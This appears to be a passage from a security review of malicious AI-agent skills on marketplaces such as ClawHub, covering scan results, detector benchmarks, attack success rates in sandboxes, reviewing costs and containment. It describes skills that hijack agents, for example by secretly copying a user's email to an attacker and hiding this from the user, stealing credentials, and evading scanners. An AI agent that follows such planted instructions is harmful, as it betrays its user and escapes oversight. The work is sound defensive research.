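Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills they had collected on 20 April. Their program translates a skill's written instructions into a simple form of code, joins this to the bundled scripts, and traces where data comes from and goes. It can therefore recognise a skill whose instructions call for a "backup" while its script sends the file to a stranger, even if neither part looks alarming alone. The program flagged 2,473 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 627 of them after test runs and a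 manual review.

The fourth analysis, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), is the largest by a security company, with a reported 35,878 submitted skills. A marketplace's malicious rate can't be calculated from submissions, because they depend on who sends files and why. ClawHub routinely checks every published skill with VirusTotal, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), whereas a user may submit a skill because it already looks suspicious.

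| Scan | Date | Sample | Method of confirmation | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Test runs, then two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3 February 2026 | 3,984 skills, from a historical copy of ClawHub | Manual review of some flagged skills | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April 2026 | 66,157 skills on ClawHub | Test runs and manual review | 627 | 0.95% |
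| VirusTotal | Published October 2026 | 35,878 submitted skills | — | — | No marketplace rate |

### What the scans miss

The confirmed counts are probably too low. Liu and colleagues sampled 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and judged that 1.9% were malicious skills the test runs had missed. If the same share holds for all 4,130, about 78 of them would be malicious, and the overall rate would rise from 0.16% to 0.24%.

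Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that runs only under a condition, such as a certain date or type of machine, that did not arise during the 60-second test. If all such skills were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%. That seems too high, since harmless code can also wait for a condition and the researchers had found most of the 605 rejected skills harmless. Still, the range of possible rates is wide, and a longer test would narrow it.

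The researchers did not run the full procedure on the 94,093 skills that the first search also left unflagged. They checked a small sample to obtain 150 harmless skills for a separate test, and replaced 12 on which they disagreed. Even a random sample of 150 with no malicious skills would still be compatible with a malicious rate of up to 2%, or nearly 1,900 unflagged skills.

Every detector has blind spots of this kind. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* quoted OpenClaw's warning that a skill can use ordinary language to direct an agent to do harm without matching any virus signature. VirusTotal (2026) explained in February that its newer analysis tries to address this by having a language model summarise what the whole skill does, including its scripts. Such a model can recognise harmful instructions that have no known signature,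 but it can also misread them.

Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills is almost certainly too low, because Koi had counted 341 on ClawHub two days earlier. Koi's count would be 8.6% of Snyk's sample, which was larger than Koi's.

Liu and colleagues may also have counted a few research demonstrations as malicious. One of their 157 skills is a copy of a PowerPoint skill with an added backup script that uploads the user's file. Zhao and colleagues describe a PowerPoint skill with the same kind of script and trace it to a GitHub repository called promptinject-agent-skills, a name that suggests a research demonstration. A test run can show that a skill sends files to a stranger, but not whether the publisher hoped to profit from them.

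### Why the rates differ

Liu and colleagues collected their skills from different registries than the other two teams, and before most of ClawHavoc's uploads. Their rate also goes out of date quickly, since they found about 1.2 million skills when they looked again later in 2026, 12.6 times as many as before.

A historical record of a marketplace and a snapshot of its current listings give different rates of malicious skills. Suppose an attacker publishes two malicious skills a day, one that the marketplace removes after a day and one that lasts for 30 days. After 30 days, the historical record contains 30 of each, while a snapshot contains one of the first kind and 30 of the second. Snapshots therefore overrepresent the skills that last, which are also the most profitable if they attract as many installs per day as the others. If the marketplace removes malicious skills faster, its snapshot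 rate will fall even if attackers publish as many as before.

The largest differences come from counting automatically flagged skills as confirmed malicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's own scans marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious in March 2026, about 49 times the rate Zhao and colleagues confirmed on the same marketplace in April. Some of the flagged skills may be malicious ones that Zhao and colleagues missed, but only a few can be if their manual review was anywhere near complete.

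Many flagged skills are vulnerable rather than malicious. Besides the 534 skills with critical problems, Snyk found 1,467 with an issue at another severity level. Among ClawHub skills, 17.7% were flagged for reading outside content, such as web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues describe such findings as exposure to risk, not evidence of intent.

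The skill that connects agents to Moltbook downloads its instructions again from Moltbook's server every few hours, so whoever controls the server can change what every connected agent does. The Snyk team put the number of users at 1.5 million. In terms of the payoff formula, Moltbook's operator already has a large privilege gain. The skill isn't malicious, because the operator has shown no intention of using that access to do harm, but an attacker who took over the server would get the same access without publishing a skill.

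### Reading the code around a flagged skill

Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many scanner flags remain when an analyst also looks at the project a skill belongs to. They gathered 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces, ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. On ClawHub, the share of skills flagged varied widely by scanner, from 16.7% with Cisco's to 41.9% with OpenClaw's. On skills.sh, the marketplace's three partner scanners flagged between 3.8% and 13.8%.

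Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 72% of those were flagged by only one. All five flagged just 33. If most flagged skills were plainly malicious, the scanners should have agreed more often.

The researchers then selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged as risky. They left out ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding GitHub project, and sampled 3,000 combinations of a skill and a repository, of which they could download 2,887. They used a language model to compare each skill with the repository's description and up to three of its code files, and to assess whether the skill served the same purpose as the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. For example, a skill that reads login keys is alarming on its own but makes sense in a project for managing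 servers.

Fifteen combinations, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it isn't comparable with the 0.16% and 0.95% in the registry scans. If the sample was representative, about 42 of the 8,153 flagged combinations would look suspicious. The check cost about one cent per combination.

The result is good evidence that most flags are false alarms, but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 combinations are safe. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all harmless, but with a sample that small, up to 15% of the repositories could still be malicious.

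An attacker can also copy the project around a skill. The attacker who cloned the Paperclip skills on skills.sh did this, so those skills would have matched their context. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully built repository could get past their check. Copying public code takes almost no effort, so this screening would do little to make publishing malicious skills harder once attackers expect it.

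### A few publishers account for most malicious skills

On ClawHub, two accounts published 88% of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious: hightower6eu published 354 and sakaen736jih published 198. In Liu and colleagues' data, one publisher on skillsmp.com was responsible for 85 of the 157. Each of its skills imitated a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare, but all of them shared the same 26 lines of text. The publisher changed the parts a user would see and reused much of the rest, so each additional skill took little work.

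These three publishers account for most of the difference between the two scans. Excluding their skills lowers the confirmed malicious rate from 0.16% to 0.07% in Liu and colleagues' sample and from 0.95% to 0.11% on ClawHub. This reduces the ClawHub rate from six times Liu and colleagues' rate to about one and a half times. A marketplace's malicious rate therefore depends heavily on whether one prolific attacker is active there, and a single scan predicts the next month's rate poorly.

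Publishing every skill from one account takes little effort, but the detection of one skill can then get all of them removed. Suppose each of 354 skills independently has a 0.1% chance of being detected per day. The marketplace then has about a 30% chance of detecting at least one on a given day. If it responds by removing everything the account has published, the skills stay listed for 3.4 days on average, compared with 1,000 days for a lone skill with the same chance of detection.

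The attacker could avoid this by spreading the skills over many accounts, but would have to create and age those accounts. Using one account also carries no penalty if the marketplace removes only the skills that somebody reports. ClawHub may have worked that way at first. On 5 February, two skills were still available from zaycv, an account that Snyk had identified as the source of more than 40 similar skills. By 15 July, ClawHub had removed all the malicious skills from the two largest publishers in Zhao and colleagues' data.

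### How long malicious skills stay listed

The scans don't report both publication and removal dates for the skills they confirmed as malicious, so their data can't show exactly how long each one stayed listed. They do show which skills were still listed on certain days, which puts some limits on that time.

Snyk's and Antiy CERT's reports together give a minimum listing time for one skill. Eight of Snyk's 76 malicious skills were still available on 5 February, including a Polymarket trading bot from the account aslaep123. Antiy CERT dated that account's upload of a Polymarket bot to 27 January. If this was the same skill, it had been live for at least nine days. The attacker in the earlier money example, who gets 10 installs a day, breaks even after 2.1 days.

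Liu and colleagues reported all 157 malicious skills they found to the directories. By the time they submitted their paper, 147 had been removed, and the other ten were removed later. They write that the skills went undetected for three months. That is roughly the time between the format's introduction in October 2025 and their scan in January, so it is the longest any skill could have been listed, not a measured average. Removal may also have been incomplete, because the two directories only index skills, and deleting an entry doesn't delete the files from GitHub.

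The follow-up by Zhao and colleagues covers the most skills. Of the 627 they confirmed in the April snapshot, only 23 were still identifiable in ClawHub's records on 15 July, 86 days later. Most of the skills therefore did not stay up indefinitely, but we can't tell how long they lasted, because a skill that ClawHub removed on 21 April and one it removed on 14 July both count as gone. The follow-up also leaves out how long each skill had been on the marketplace before 20 April.

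It is unclear how long the largest group, the 354 skills from hightower6eu, stayed live. Antiy CERT attributed the same number of skills to that account in the mass upload of 31 January. ClawHub had reportedly removed those skills by 3 February, but Zhao and colleagues describe their April collection as publicly available skills. If the 354 were the same skills and had stayed up throughout, they were live for at least 79 days. If the collection included records of skills that ClawHub had already taken down, they may have been live for only three days.

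Users may not have been able to install all 23 of the "identifiable" skills. ClawHub had labelled 19 of them as malicious and four as suspicious. Unit 42 reports that the marketplace blocks downloads of skills its scanners flag as malicious, so perhaps only the four suspicious ones could still bring the attacker new victims.

The 75 skills that did not come from the two largest publishers would have stayed live for roughly 73 days on average, if all of them were live on 20 April and ClawHub removed them at a steady rate. This estimate is based on the 23 that were left after 86 days. If only the four suspicious skills are counted as live, the average falls to about 29 days. Both figures are well above the 10 days assumed in the money example. But they probably overstate the average for everything attackers upload, because they cover only skills that lasted long enough to appear in a snapshot.

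### Thieves and hijackers

Liu and colleagues divide most of the 157 malicious skills in their study into two types. The 110 Data Thieves download and run outside code, and many also collect passwords and keys to send to the attacker. The 16 Agent Hijackers contain instructions that override the user's wishes or the agent's safety rules. One hijacking skill made the agent send the attacker a hidden copy of every email and told it not to tell the user. Eight skills combined both methods, and the remaining 23 used neither.

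Faster removal of malicious skills from users' machines would hurt hijackers more than thieves. A hijacker typically earns only while the agent continues to follow the skill's instructions, so the email skill brings in nothing new once the user uninstalls it. A thief has the credentials as soon as the skill sends them, and the victim has to change the passwords and revoke the keys even after deleting the skill. Short-lived credentials would therefore hurt thieves more than hijackers.

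Liu and colleagues conclude that attackers have split into two camps, but the evidence that most attackers specialise is thin. Only eight skills both ran outside code and contained instruction overrides, when about 18 would be expected if the two were unrelated. The publisher with 85 near-identical skills has a large influence on this result, because at least 83 of its skills ran outside code. If none of them contained an instruction override, the expected number with both among everyone else's 72 skills would be about 12, and a count of eight could easily be chance. The types are still a useful description of what the skills do.

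### From listings to installs

These scans provide no usable figures for installs before removal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention malicious skills with significant download counts before removal but give no numbers, and Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues publish no install counts for the skills they confirmed as malicious. Liu and colleagues note that registry operators have download logs, which would show how many installs each malicious skill received and when.

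Without install counts for the malicious skills, nobody can convert their share of listings into a share of installs. *After the Party* found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills received 46.93% of downloads. If malicious skills made up 0.95% of listings, they would account for about 0.6% of downloads if all were typical of the other 90%, and about 4.4% if all were typical of the top 10%. The attacker's takings would be nearly eight times larger in the second case, but a registry scan would give the same result in both.

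Popular skills can also be malicious. iTnews reported that Jason Meller of the password-manager company 1Password found malware behind a very popular ClawHub skill called "Twitter". One such skill could have more victims than hundreds of malicious skills that almost nobody installs.

The reward for taking over an abandoned project could vary widely. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven GitHub repositories whose former names an outsider could have claimed. An attacker who did so would have inherited the listings and their reputation. Among the skills with download counts on skills.sh, the median had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. If each drew that many installs again, the attacker would earn $25 from the median skill and $2,032 from the most popular, at the earlier average of $1 per install. The researchers kept the account names reserved so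 that nobody else could take them.

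## Controlled experiments: what detection and containment achieve and cost

Download logs would show how many people installed a malicious skill, but not what share of those installs gave the attacker anything. To help estimate that share, q in the payoff model, researchers can install malicious skills on test machines and record what happens. These experiments can also measure how many malicious skills a detector catches, how many harmless ones it flags, and what each check costs the defender.

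### After installation

SafeClawArena is a collection of 406 attacks on OpenClaw and two related agents, 100 of which start from a malicious skill. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran each attack in a fresh copy of a working agent, with fake passwords and keys planted in its files. A simulated user made an ordinary request, such as setting up a new project. A program then searched nine places, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs, for the fake passwords and keys. An attack counted as successful if the skill had its intended effect.

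The 100 skill tasks form five groups of 20. In three groups, the harm comes from written instructions that have the agent gather credentials in a hidden file, save a standing instruction to display credentials later, or accept a false claim that access needs no approval. In the fourth, the skill includes a plugin, which is code that runs inside the agent's host software. In the fifth, a bundled script collects credentials while doing its advertised job.

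Niu and colleagues also tested two variants of OpenClaw. NemoClaw, Nvidia's version, runs the host software and the agent's tools under separate user accounts. SeClaw has fewer features and more security checks. The table gives the share of the 100 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 73% | 73% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 76% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 61% | 29% |
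| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 64% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 47% | 18% |
| Average | 68.0% | 64.2% | 24.8% |

The plugin attacks always succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used, because plugin code runs without passing through the model. They always failed on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills. Without the 20 plugin tasks, the average success rate is 60% on OpenClaw and 31% on SeClaw.

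A better model helps more against malicious written instructions than against malicious scripts bundled with a skill. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to follow a backup skill that claimed an earlier security audit had authorised it to display passwords, while GPT-5.1-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash both complied. But on NemoClaw, the bundled scripts succeeded in 16 of 20 tasks with Opus and eight of 20 with GPT-5.4. Niu and colleagues suggest that Opus follows instructions more faithfully, and so is more willing to run a script that the user has asked for. Newer models have since replaced these, and may do better or worse.

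These success rates overstate q. Most of the attacks work only if the user makes a request that triggers the skill, which the simulated user in the experiment always did. An attack could also count as a success when the credentials only reached a hidden file or the user's own chat window, where the attacker couldn't read them. Suppose that half of the users who install a skill later make such a request, and that half of the successful attacks deliver something to the attacker. With OpenClaw's average success rate of 68%, q would then be 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.5, or 17%, close to the 20% in the earlier money example. Both halves are assumptions, so this result doesn't confirm the 20%.

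### Rules, language models and sandboxes

A defender can try to stop a malicious skill before anyone installs it. The method that takes the least computation is a rule-based scan, which searches the skill's files for patterns that often appear in attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. The scan takes a fraction of a second and always gives the same result for the same files. But a legitimate installer may contain the same command, and a harmful instruction in ordinary prose may match no pattern.

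A language model can read the instructions and scripts together and judge whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. This costs more than a rule-based scan, and the result can vary between runs.

The third method runs the skill in a sandbox and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. This shows directly what the skill does during the test, but it misses any code that waits for a condition the test doesn't produce. This problem was common in Liu and colleagues' 60-second tests.

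SkillDetonate, a detector that uses a sandbox, caught 97% of synthetic attacks and 87% of real ones, and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless skills. Because it missed 13% of real attacks, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to get one past it, compared with about 33 at the 3% miss rate for synthetic attacks.

### Twelve detectors on one test set

Developers usually test detectors on their own samples, which makes the results hard to compare. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) provides a common set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The malicious skills include 703 from real attackers on ClawHub and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214, using harmless skills as templates.

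Guo and colleagues ran every generated skill with a coding agent in a sandbox. They kept a skill if the system's records showed the intended behaviour or if a second language model was confident that it had occurred. This left 3,214 of the 3,757 candidates. Two researchers checked 300 of these by hand and agreed with every label.

For attacks made only of instructions, a candidate also passed if the agent recognised the attack and refused to carry it out. That is reasonable in a test of detectors, since a marketplace would want to remove failed attacks too, but it means the 75.8% pass rate for these attacks isn't the chance that they work on an agent.

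The comparison covered nine scanners made for skills, in 12 configurations. These six show the range:

| Detector | Method | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, full | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
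| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many scanning engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The detectors that used a language model found most of the malicious skills but also flagged many harmless ones, because skills often have good reasons to install software or ask for keys. The detectors without a language model raised fewer false alarms but missed most of the attacks. A high detection rate is easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter. Guo and colleagues also tried Attention Tracker, a defence against prompt injection, and it detected every malicious skill by flagging all 7,944 skills in the set.

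The paper's abstract says that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt-injection attacks, but in the detailed results, Sentry's full scanner detected 97.6% of them. The description better fits AI-Infra-Guard, which detected 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions.

Guo and colleagues measured false-positive rates using ClawHub's most downloaded skills as the harmless sample. All of these had passed the marketplace's own screening, which uses VirusTotal and may therefore already have removed harmless skills that VirusTotal flags by mistake. VirusTotal's false-positive rate would probably be higher than the reported 0.1% in a marketplace that hasn't screened its skills.

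### Making each scan cheaper

Language model providers charge by the amount of text the model reads, so defenders can save money by giving it less. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) first applies 530 rules to a skill. A skill that matches none of them passes. Otherwise, a language model reads the passages around the match and decides whether they are malicious.

On a test set of 1,500 harmless and 150 malicious skills, the rules alone detected 90% of the malicious skills and flagged 27.1% of the harmless ones. Adding the language model's decision lowered the detection rate to 76.9% and the false alarm rate to 1.13%. The model dismissed 389 of the rules' 406 false alarms but let through 20 of the 135 malicious skills that the rules had found.

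SkillGate took 0.8 seconds per skill on average and sent the model 77% less text than if the model had read every skill in full. Full reading detected 80.4% of the malicious skills, with 1.76% false positives. SkillGate missed about five more of the 150 attacks than full reading did. An attack that matches no rule never reaches the model, so a better model can't raise SkillGate's detection rate above 90% on this set.

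Defenders can also save money by running a small model on their own computers, which keeps private skills away from outside companies. Small models tend to lose track of the evidence in a long package, so *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first uses ordinary programs to collect the relevant evidence. The small model then works out from SKILL.md what the skill is supposed to do and judges whether the evidence fits that purpose. This method detected 86.9% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and flagged 5.1% of the harmless ones, taking 27.4 seconds per skill. AI-Infra-Guard, running on the same small model, detected 91.1% of the malicious skills but flagged 23.0% of the harmless ones and took 97.1 seconds per skill.

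For a single new submission, neither delay would matter to the attacker in the money example, who breaks even after 2.1 days on the marketplace, but a backlog might. Scanning the 67,453 skills on ClawHub in June one at a time would take about 21 days with SkillLite and 76 days with AI-Infra-Guard, though a marketplace could run many scans at once.

In *SkillMutator*, Kim, Song and Shin (2026) trained a small local model on examples of a larger model's reasoning and tested it on 76 malicious versions of Anthropic's official skills. It detected 67 (88.2%), while GPT-5.4 detected 66. Each scan cost $0.00414 with the local model, based on renting the hardware for $1.10 an hour, and $0.02754 with GPT-5.4.

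Kim and colleagues divide the cost per scan by the detection rate, which gives $0.00469 per detected attack for the local scanner and $0.03171 for GPT-5.4. This compares scanners better than the cost per scan alone. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.00178 per scan but found only 23.7% of the attacks, so each detection cost $0.00753.

The calculation assumes that every skill is malicious, as in the test. On a marketplace, the defender also pays to scan the harmless ones. If 1% of skills are malicious, the local scanner checks 100 skills for each malicious one, and the cost per detected attack rises to 47 cents. At 0.16%, the lowest confirmed rate in the registry scans, the cost is $2.93. That is still cheap, but it is 625 times the published figure and doesn't include anyone's time to check the results.

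### From test sets to new attacks

Detection rates can change a lot with the sample. VirusTotal found 21.6% of all the malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 87.9% of the 703 from real attackers, so it would look like one of the best detectors if the test included only real attacks. Snyk's scanner also did better on the real attacks (77.2%, compared with 28.7% overall), while AI-Infra-Guard did worse (74.0%, compared with 86.6%).

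The real sample is narrow, however. Two accounts published 81% of its skills, and 86.6% of the skills install malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that install malware but only three of the 33 that steal credentials directly. The real sample is the better guide to how VirusTotal would do against another campaign like ClawHavoc, but VirusTotal's detection rate on it would be badly misleading if attackers switched to stealing credentials without separate malware.

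SkillWard, an open-source scanner, had the opposite problem. Ou and colleagues measured its detection rate at 60.7% on MalSkillBench and 82.1% on SkillTrustBench, but only 7.1%, or 11 skills, on the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. One publisher's 85 near-identical skills make up more than half of that sample, but they don't explain the whole drop. Even if SkillWard missed all 85, it found only 11 of the other 72. SkillLite's own detection rate was 96.1% on SkillTrustBench and 73.7% on Liu and colleagues' sample.

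A scanner's settings also affect its detection rate. With GPT-5.4-mini as its language model, Cisco's scanner detected 92.7% of malicious skills in MalSkillBench and 18.0% in the test of SkillGate. In the SkillGate test, Yang and colleagues counted only findings the scanner graded critical, which reduced its false positives to 0.73%. The two tests also used different skills, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the stricter setting.

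Real marketplaces also contain borderline cases that test sets leave out. When Kim and colleagues tried their local scanner on ClawHub, it flagged 73 of 100 skills that the marketplace had labelled suspicious, compared with 88.2% in the main test. ClawHub hides its clearly malicious skills from the public catalogue, so the sample excluded the ones that are easiest to detect.

All these results come from tests on attacks that already existed. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know that SkillGate is in use and hasn't seen its rules, and they tested it on handmade malicious skills. Kim and colleagues found that attackers can evade install-time scanners. Detection rates measured on old or artificial attacks are therefore probably higher than they would be against attackers who adapt to the defence.

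### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that is right 98% of the time about harmless skills can produce mostly false alarms, because a marketplace has so many more harmless skills than malicious ones. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of flagged skills that really are malicious is

r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p))

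Among 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious, a detector with SkillDetonate's rates on synthetic attacks would catch 97 of the 100 malicious skills. It would also flag 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 198, so only about a third of its 295 flags would be correct. If 0.16% of the skills were malicious, the detector would catch 15 or 16 of the 16 and still raise about 200 false alarms, so about 7% of its flags would be correct.

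The same calculation for other detectors gives very different workloads. The rates come from different test sets, so the table doesn't rank the detectors.

| Detector | Correct flags, 1% malicious | False alarms, 1% malicious | Share correct, 1% malicious | Share correct, 0.16% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 22 | 10 | 69% | 26% |
| SkillGate | 77 | 112 | 41% | 10% |
| SkillDetonate | 97 | 198 | 33% | 7% |
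| SkillLite | 87 | 505 | 15% | 3% |
| Kim and colleagues' local scanner | 88 | 792 | 10% | 2% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | 98 | 2,319 | 4% | 0.7% |

The false-positive rate has a much larger effect here than the detection rate. Sentry's scanner finds one more malicious skill than SkillDetonate but raises over 2,000 more false alarms. VirusTotal's flags are the most reliable, but it misses 78 of the 100 malicious skills.

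Some of these rates are also uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimated theirs from eight false alarms among 100 harmless ClawHub skills. With so few skills, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%, or 400 to 1,500 false alarms per 10,000 harmless skills.

### Paying for the decision

Someone has to review each flag. If a review takes 15 minutes and the reviewer earns $60 an hour, each flag costs $15. The 295 flags in the first example then cost $4,425 to review, or $46 for each malicious skill found. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, that figure rises to about $208. Scanning all 10,000 skills at the price of Kim and colleagues' local model would cost only $41. Because almost all the defender's money goes on review, halving the number of false alarms in the first example would save nearly $1,500, compared with about $20 from halving the price of a scan.

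A marketplace could avoid reviewing flagged skills by rejecting them all. If 1% of skills were malicious, it would reject two harmless skills for every malicious one, and if 0.16% were, about 13. Publishers of the harmless skills would have to appeal, so the marketplace would still have to review those skills later, and the appeals would take up the publishers' time as well.

A second automatic check removes more false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates but fully independent errors would reduce the 198 false alarms to about four and still confirm 94 of the 97 malicious skills. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent, since most of them are prone to flag a legitimate password manager. In SkillGate, a language model removed 96% of the rules' false alarms, but also 15% of their correct detections.

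Marketplaces can also reserve automatic blocking for the most serious findings. SkillGate raised an average of 17 false alarms across three runs on the same 1,500 harmless skills. Only about three of the 17 were serious enough to block automatically, so a marketplace could hold the other 14 for review. The individual runs gave seven, 24 and 20 false alarms, and Yang and colleagues suspect that an update to the language model between runs may have contributed to the variation. A harmless skill may therefore pass one week and fail the next without any change to its files.

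This spending affects the attacker only if it changes the chance that a malicious skill gets through. In the money example, where each attempt costs $1 and the attacker forfeits nothing, a screen that stops 87% of malicious skills lowers the attacker's profit from $79 to about $72, and one that stops 97% lowers it to about $47.

False alarms can still help the attacker if they use up the reviewers' time. Suppose a marketplace can review only 100 of the 295 flagged skills, chosen at random, and publishes the rest. The reviewers will see about 33 of the 97 malicious skills that the detector found. The screen then stops only 33% of malicious skills, even though the detector catches 97%, and the attacker's profit is $78.50, almost the same as with no screen. Holding back the unreviewed skills would stop the malicious ones, but honest publishers would wait longer as the queue grew.

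### Limiting what an installed skill can do

With containment, the host software applies the same limits to every skill, so containment doesn't depend on telling malicious skills from harmless ones, and no reviewer has to sort true alarms from false ones. The developer of the host software does most of the work once, whereas a marketplace has to review every new batch of submissions. The remaining drawback is that some harmless skills lose access they need.

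RuntimeTickets applies this idea to outgoing data by restricting what a skill may send and to whom. A skill that extracts text from PDFs doesn't need to send anything, so the host software can block all its outgoing traffic. A translation skill needs to send the user's text to one service. A backup skill is harder to restrict because it may have to send any file to an address the user chooses later. The backup fails if the limits are too strict, and if users have to approve every transfer, some will start approving them all without looking.

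In the payoff model, such limits lower q, because a skill that reads a password but can't send it anywhere earns the attacker nothing. These limits would do less against a skill like money-radar, which earns commission without sending out stolen data.

The attack success rates in SafeClawArena give some idea of how much containment can achieve. If the attacker's revenue in the money example fell in proportion to them, NemoClaw's separate user accounts would reduce the profit from $79 to about $73, and SeClaw would reduce it to about $15. NemoClaw separates the host software from the agent's tools but doesn't check each action that a skill directs, which probably explains its small effect.

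SeClaw can restrict skills to the user's working folder and block certain commands. In the three groups of attacks that rely on written instructions, attack success rates were on average 28 percentage points lower on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues link this drop to the restrictions on skills, but they compared whole platforms and didn't test SeClaw with and without the restrictions. SeClaw also clears the agent's context between tasks, and the researchers' test program communicated with it through a different interface, so the restrictions may account for only part of the drop.

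Nearly half of SeClaw's advantage over OpenClaw on the skill tasks comes from not loading plugins. This blocks every plugin attack, but also every harmless plugin that comes with a skill. All 406 tasks in SafeClawArena are attacks, so the results don't show how many useful skills would stop working. Without that number, we can't judge whether SeClaw's protection is worth the lost functionality.

Limits can also push a leak from one place to another. SeClaw replaces some free-form messages with structured ones that have required fields, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes filled those fields with real credentials that it had kept out of its messages on OpenClaw. Attacks using hostile text in documents succeeded against Gemini in 58% of tasks on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw. For GPT-5.4, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw lowered the rate from 61% to 26%. An operator therefore has to test the limits with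 the model the agent will use.

OpenClaw hides credentials in what it displays to the user but writes them in full to a log file, where a later request can retrieve them. A credential vault gives the agent only a label for each key and inserts the real key when an authorised tool needs it. Niu and colleagues expect a vault to guard against nine of the ten kinds of data leak they tested, but not against leaks through the log file. None of the three platforms had a vault, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect. Harmless skills whose scripts read keys directly from a file would probably stop working until their authors rewrote them.

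## Comparative studies: skill marketplaces beside npm, PyPI, browser extensions and mobile apps

Attackers were uploading malicious software to npm and PyPI, which distribute JavaScript and Python packages, and to the stores for browser extensions and mobile apps long before agent skills existed. The history of these registries and stores helps separate the risks new to skills from those of any open marketplace. It also shows how much an attacker can still gain where review, permissions and removal are better established.

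### Differences that change the payoff

Most malicious packages act sooner than malicious skills do. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 newly found malicious packages on PyPI and calculates that 94.4% of malicious packages attack during installation and another 4.2% when a program imports them. Guo and colleagues point out that a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on a task. The attacker may therefore gain nothing from a user who installs the skill but never needs it.

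In the earlier money example, 20% of installs yielded something. If only half the users ever used the skill, a package that ran on every installation would yield something from 40% of installs, and the attacker's profit would rise from $79 to $179.

Skills can make up for this with the access they inherit. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) notes that browser extensions run in a sandbox and list their permissions in a manifest, while skills have neither protection. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds that Android and browsers enforce their permissions, so an app can't use what it hasn't requested. A skill can use whatever the agent's session can access. Packages are closer to skills in this respect, since code that runs during installation can also give an attacker control of the machine.

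Updates reach packages and skills differently. A developer who installs a package without specifying a version gets the current one, even if it is malicious. Many people copy skills into their own projects, and *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how these copies lose their link to the original. The copies then don't automatically receive malicious updates or security fixes made to the original.

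Users also rely on different organisations to check the skills they install. ClawHub, Snyk and Nvidia each publish security information for only one catalogue. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) therefore proposes a common marketplace, similar to a mobile app store, in which a neutral party would apply the same checks to skills from many sources.

| Point of comparison | npm and PyPI packages | Browser extensions | Android apps | Skills |
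|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to write the attack | Liu and colleagues: needs code | Liu and colleagues: needs JavaScript | Liu and colleagues: may also need an exploit to gain more access | Liu and colleagues: ordinary prose can be enough |
| When it runs | Guo and colleagues: usually at installation or import | Pandey and colleagues: in response to web pages and browser events | — | Guo and colleagues: during a task |
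| Access it inherits | Guo and colleagues: can extend to control of the machine | *Agent Skills in the Wild*: a sandbox and listed permissions | Pandey and colleagues: the permissions it requests | Pandey and colleagues: whatever the agent's session can reach |
| Who decides to install | Jia and colleagues: a developer, or software that depends on the package | *Agent Skills in the Wild*: a user, after review by the Chrome Web Store | *Scan Before You Install*: a user of an app store | *SkillCenter*: in some systems, the agent |
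| How updates arrive | Jia and colleagues: a new install takes the current version unless the instructions name another | — | — | Jia and colleagues: by an update command, but copies lose their source |
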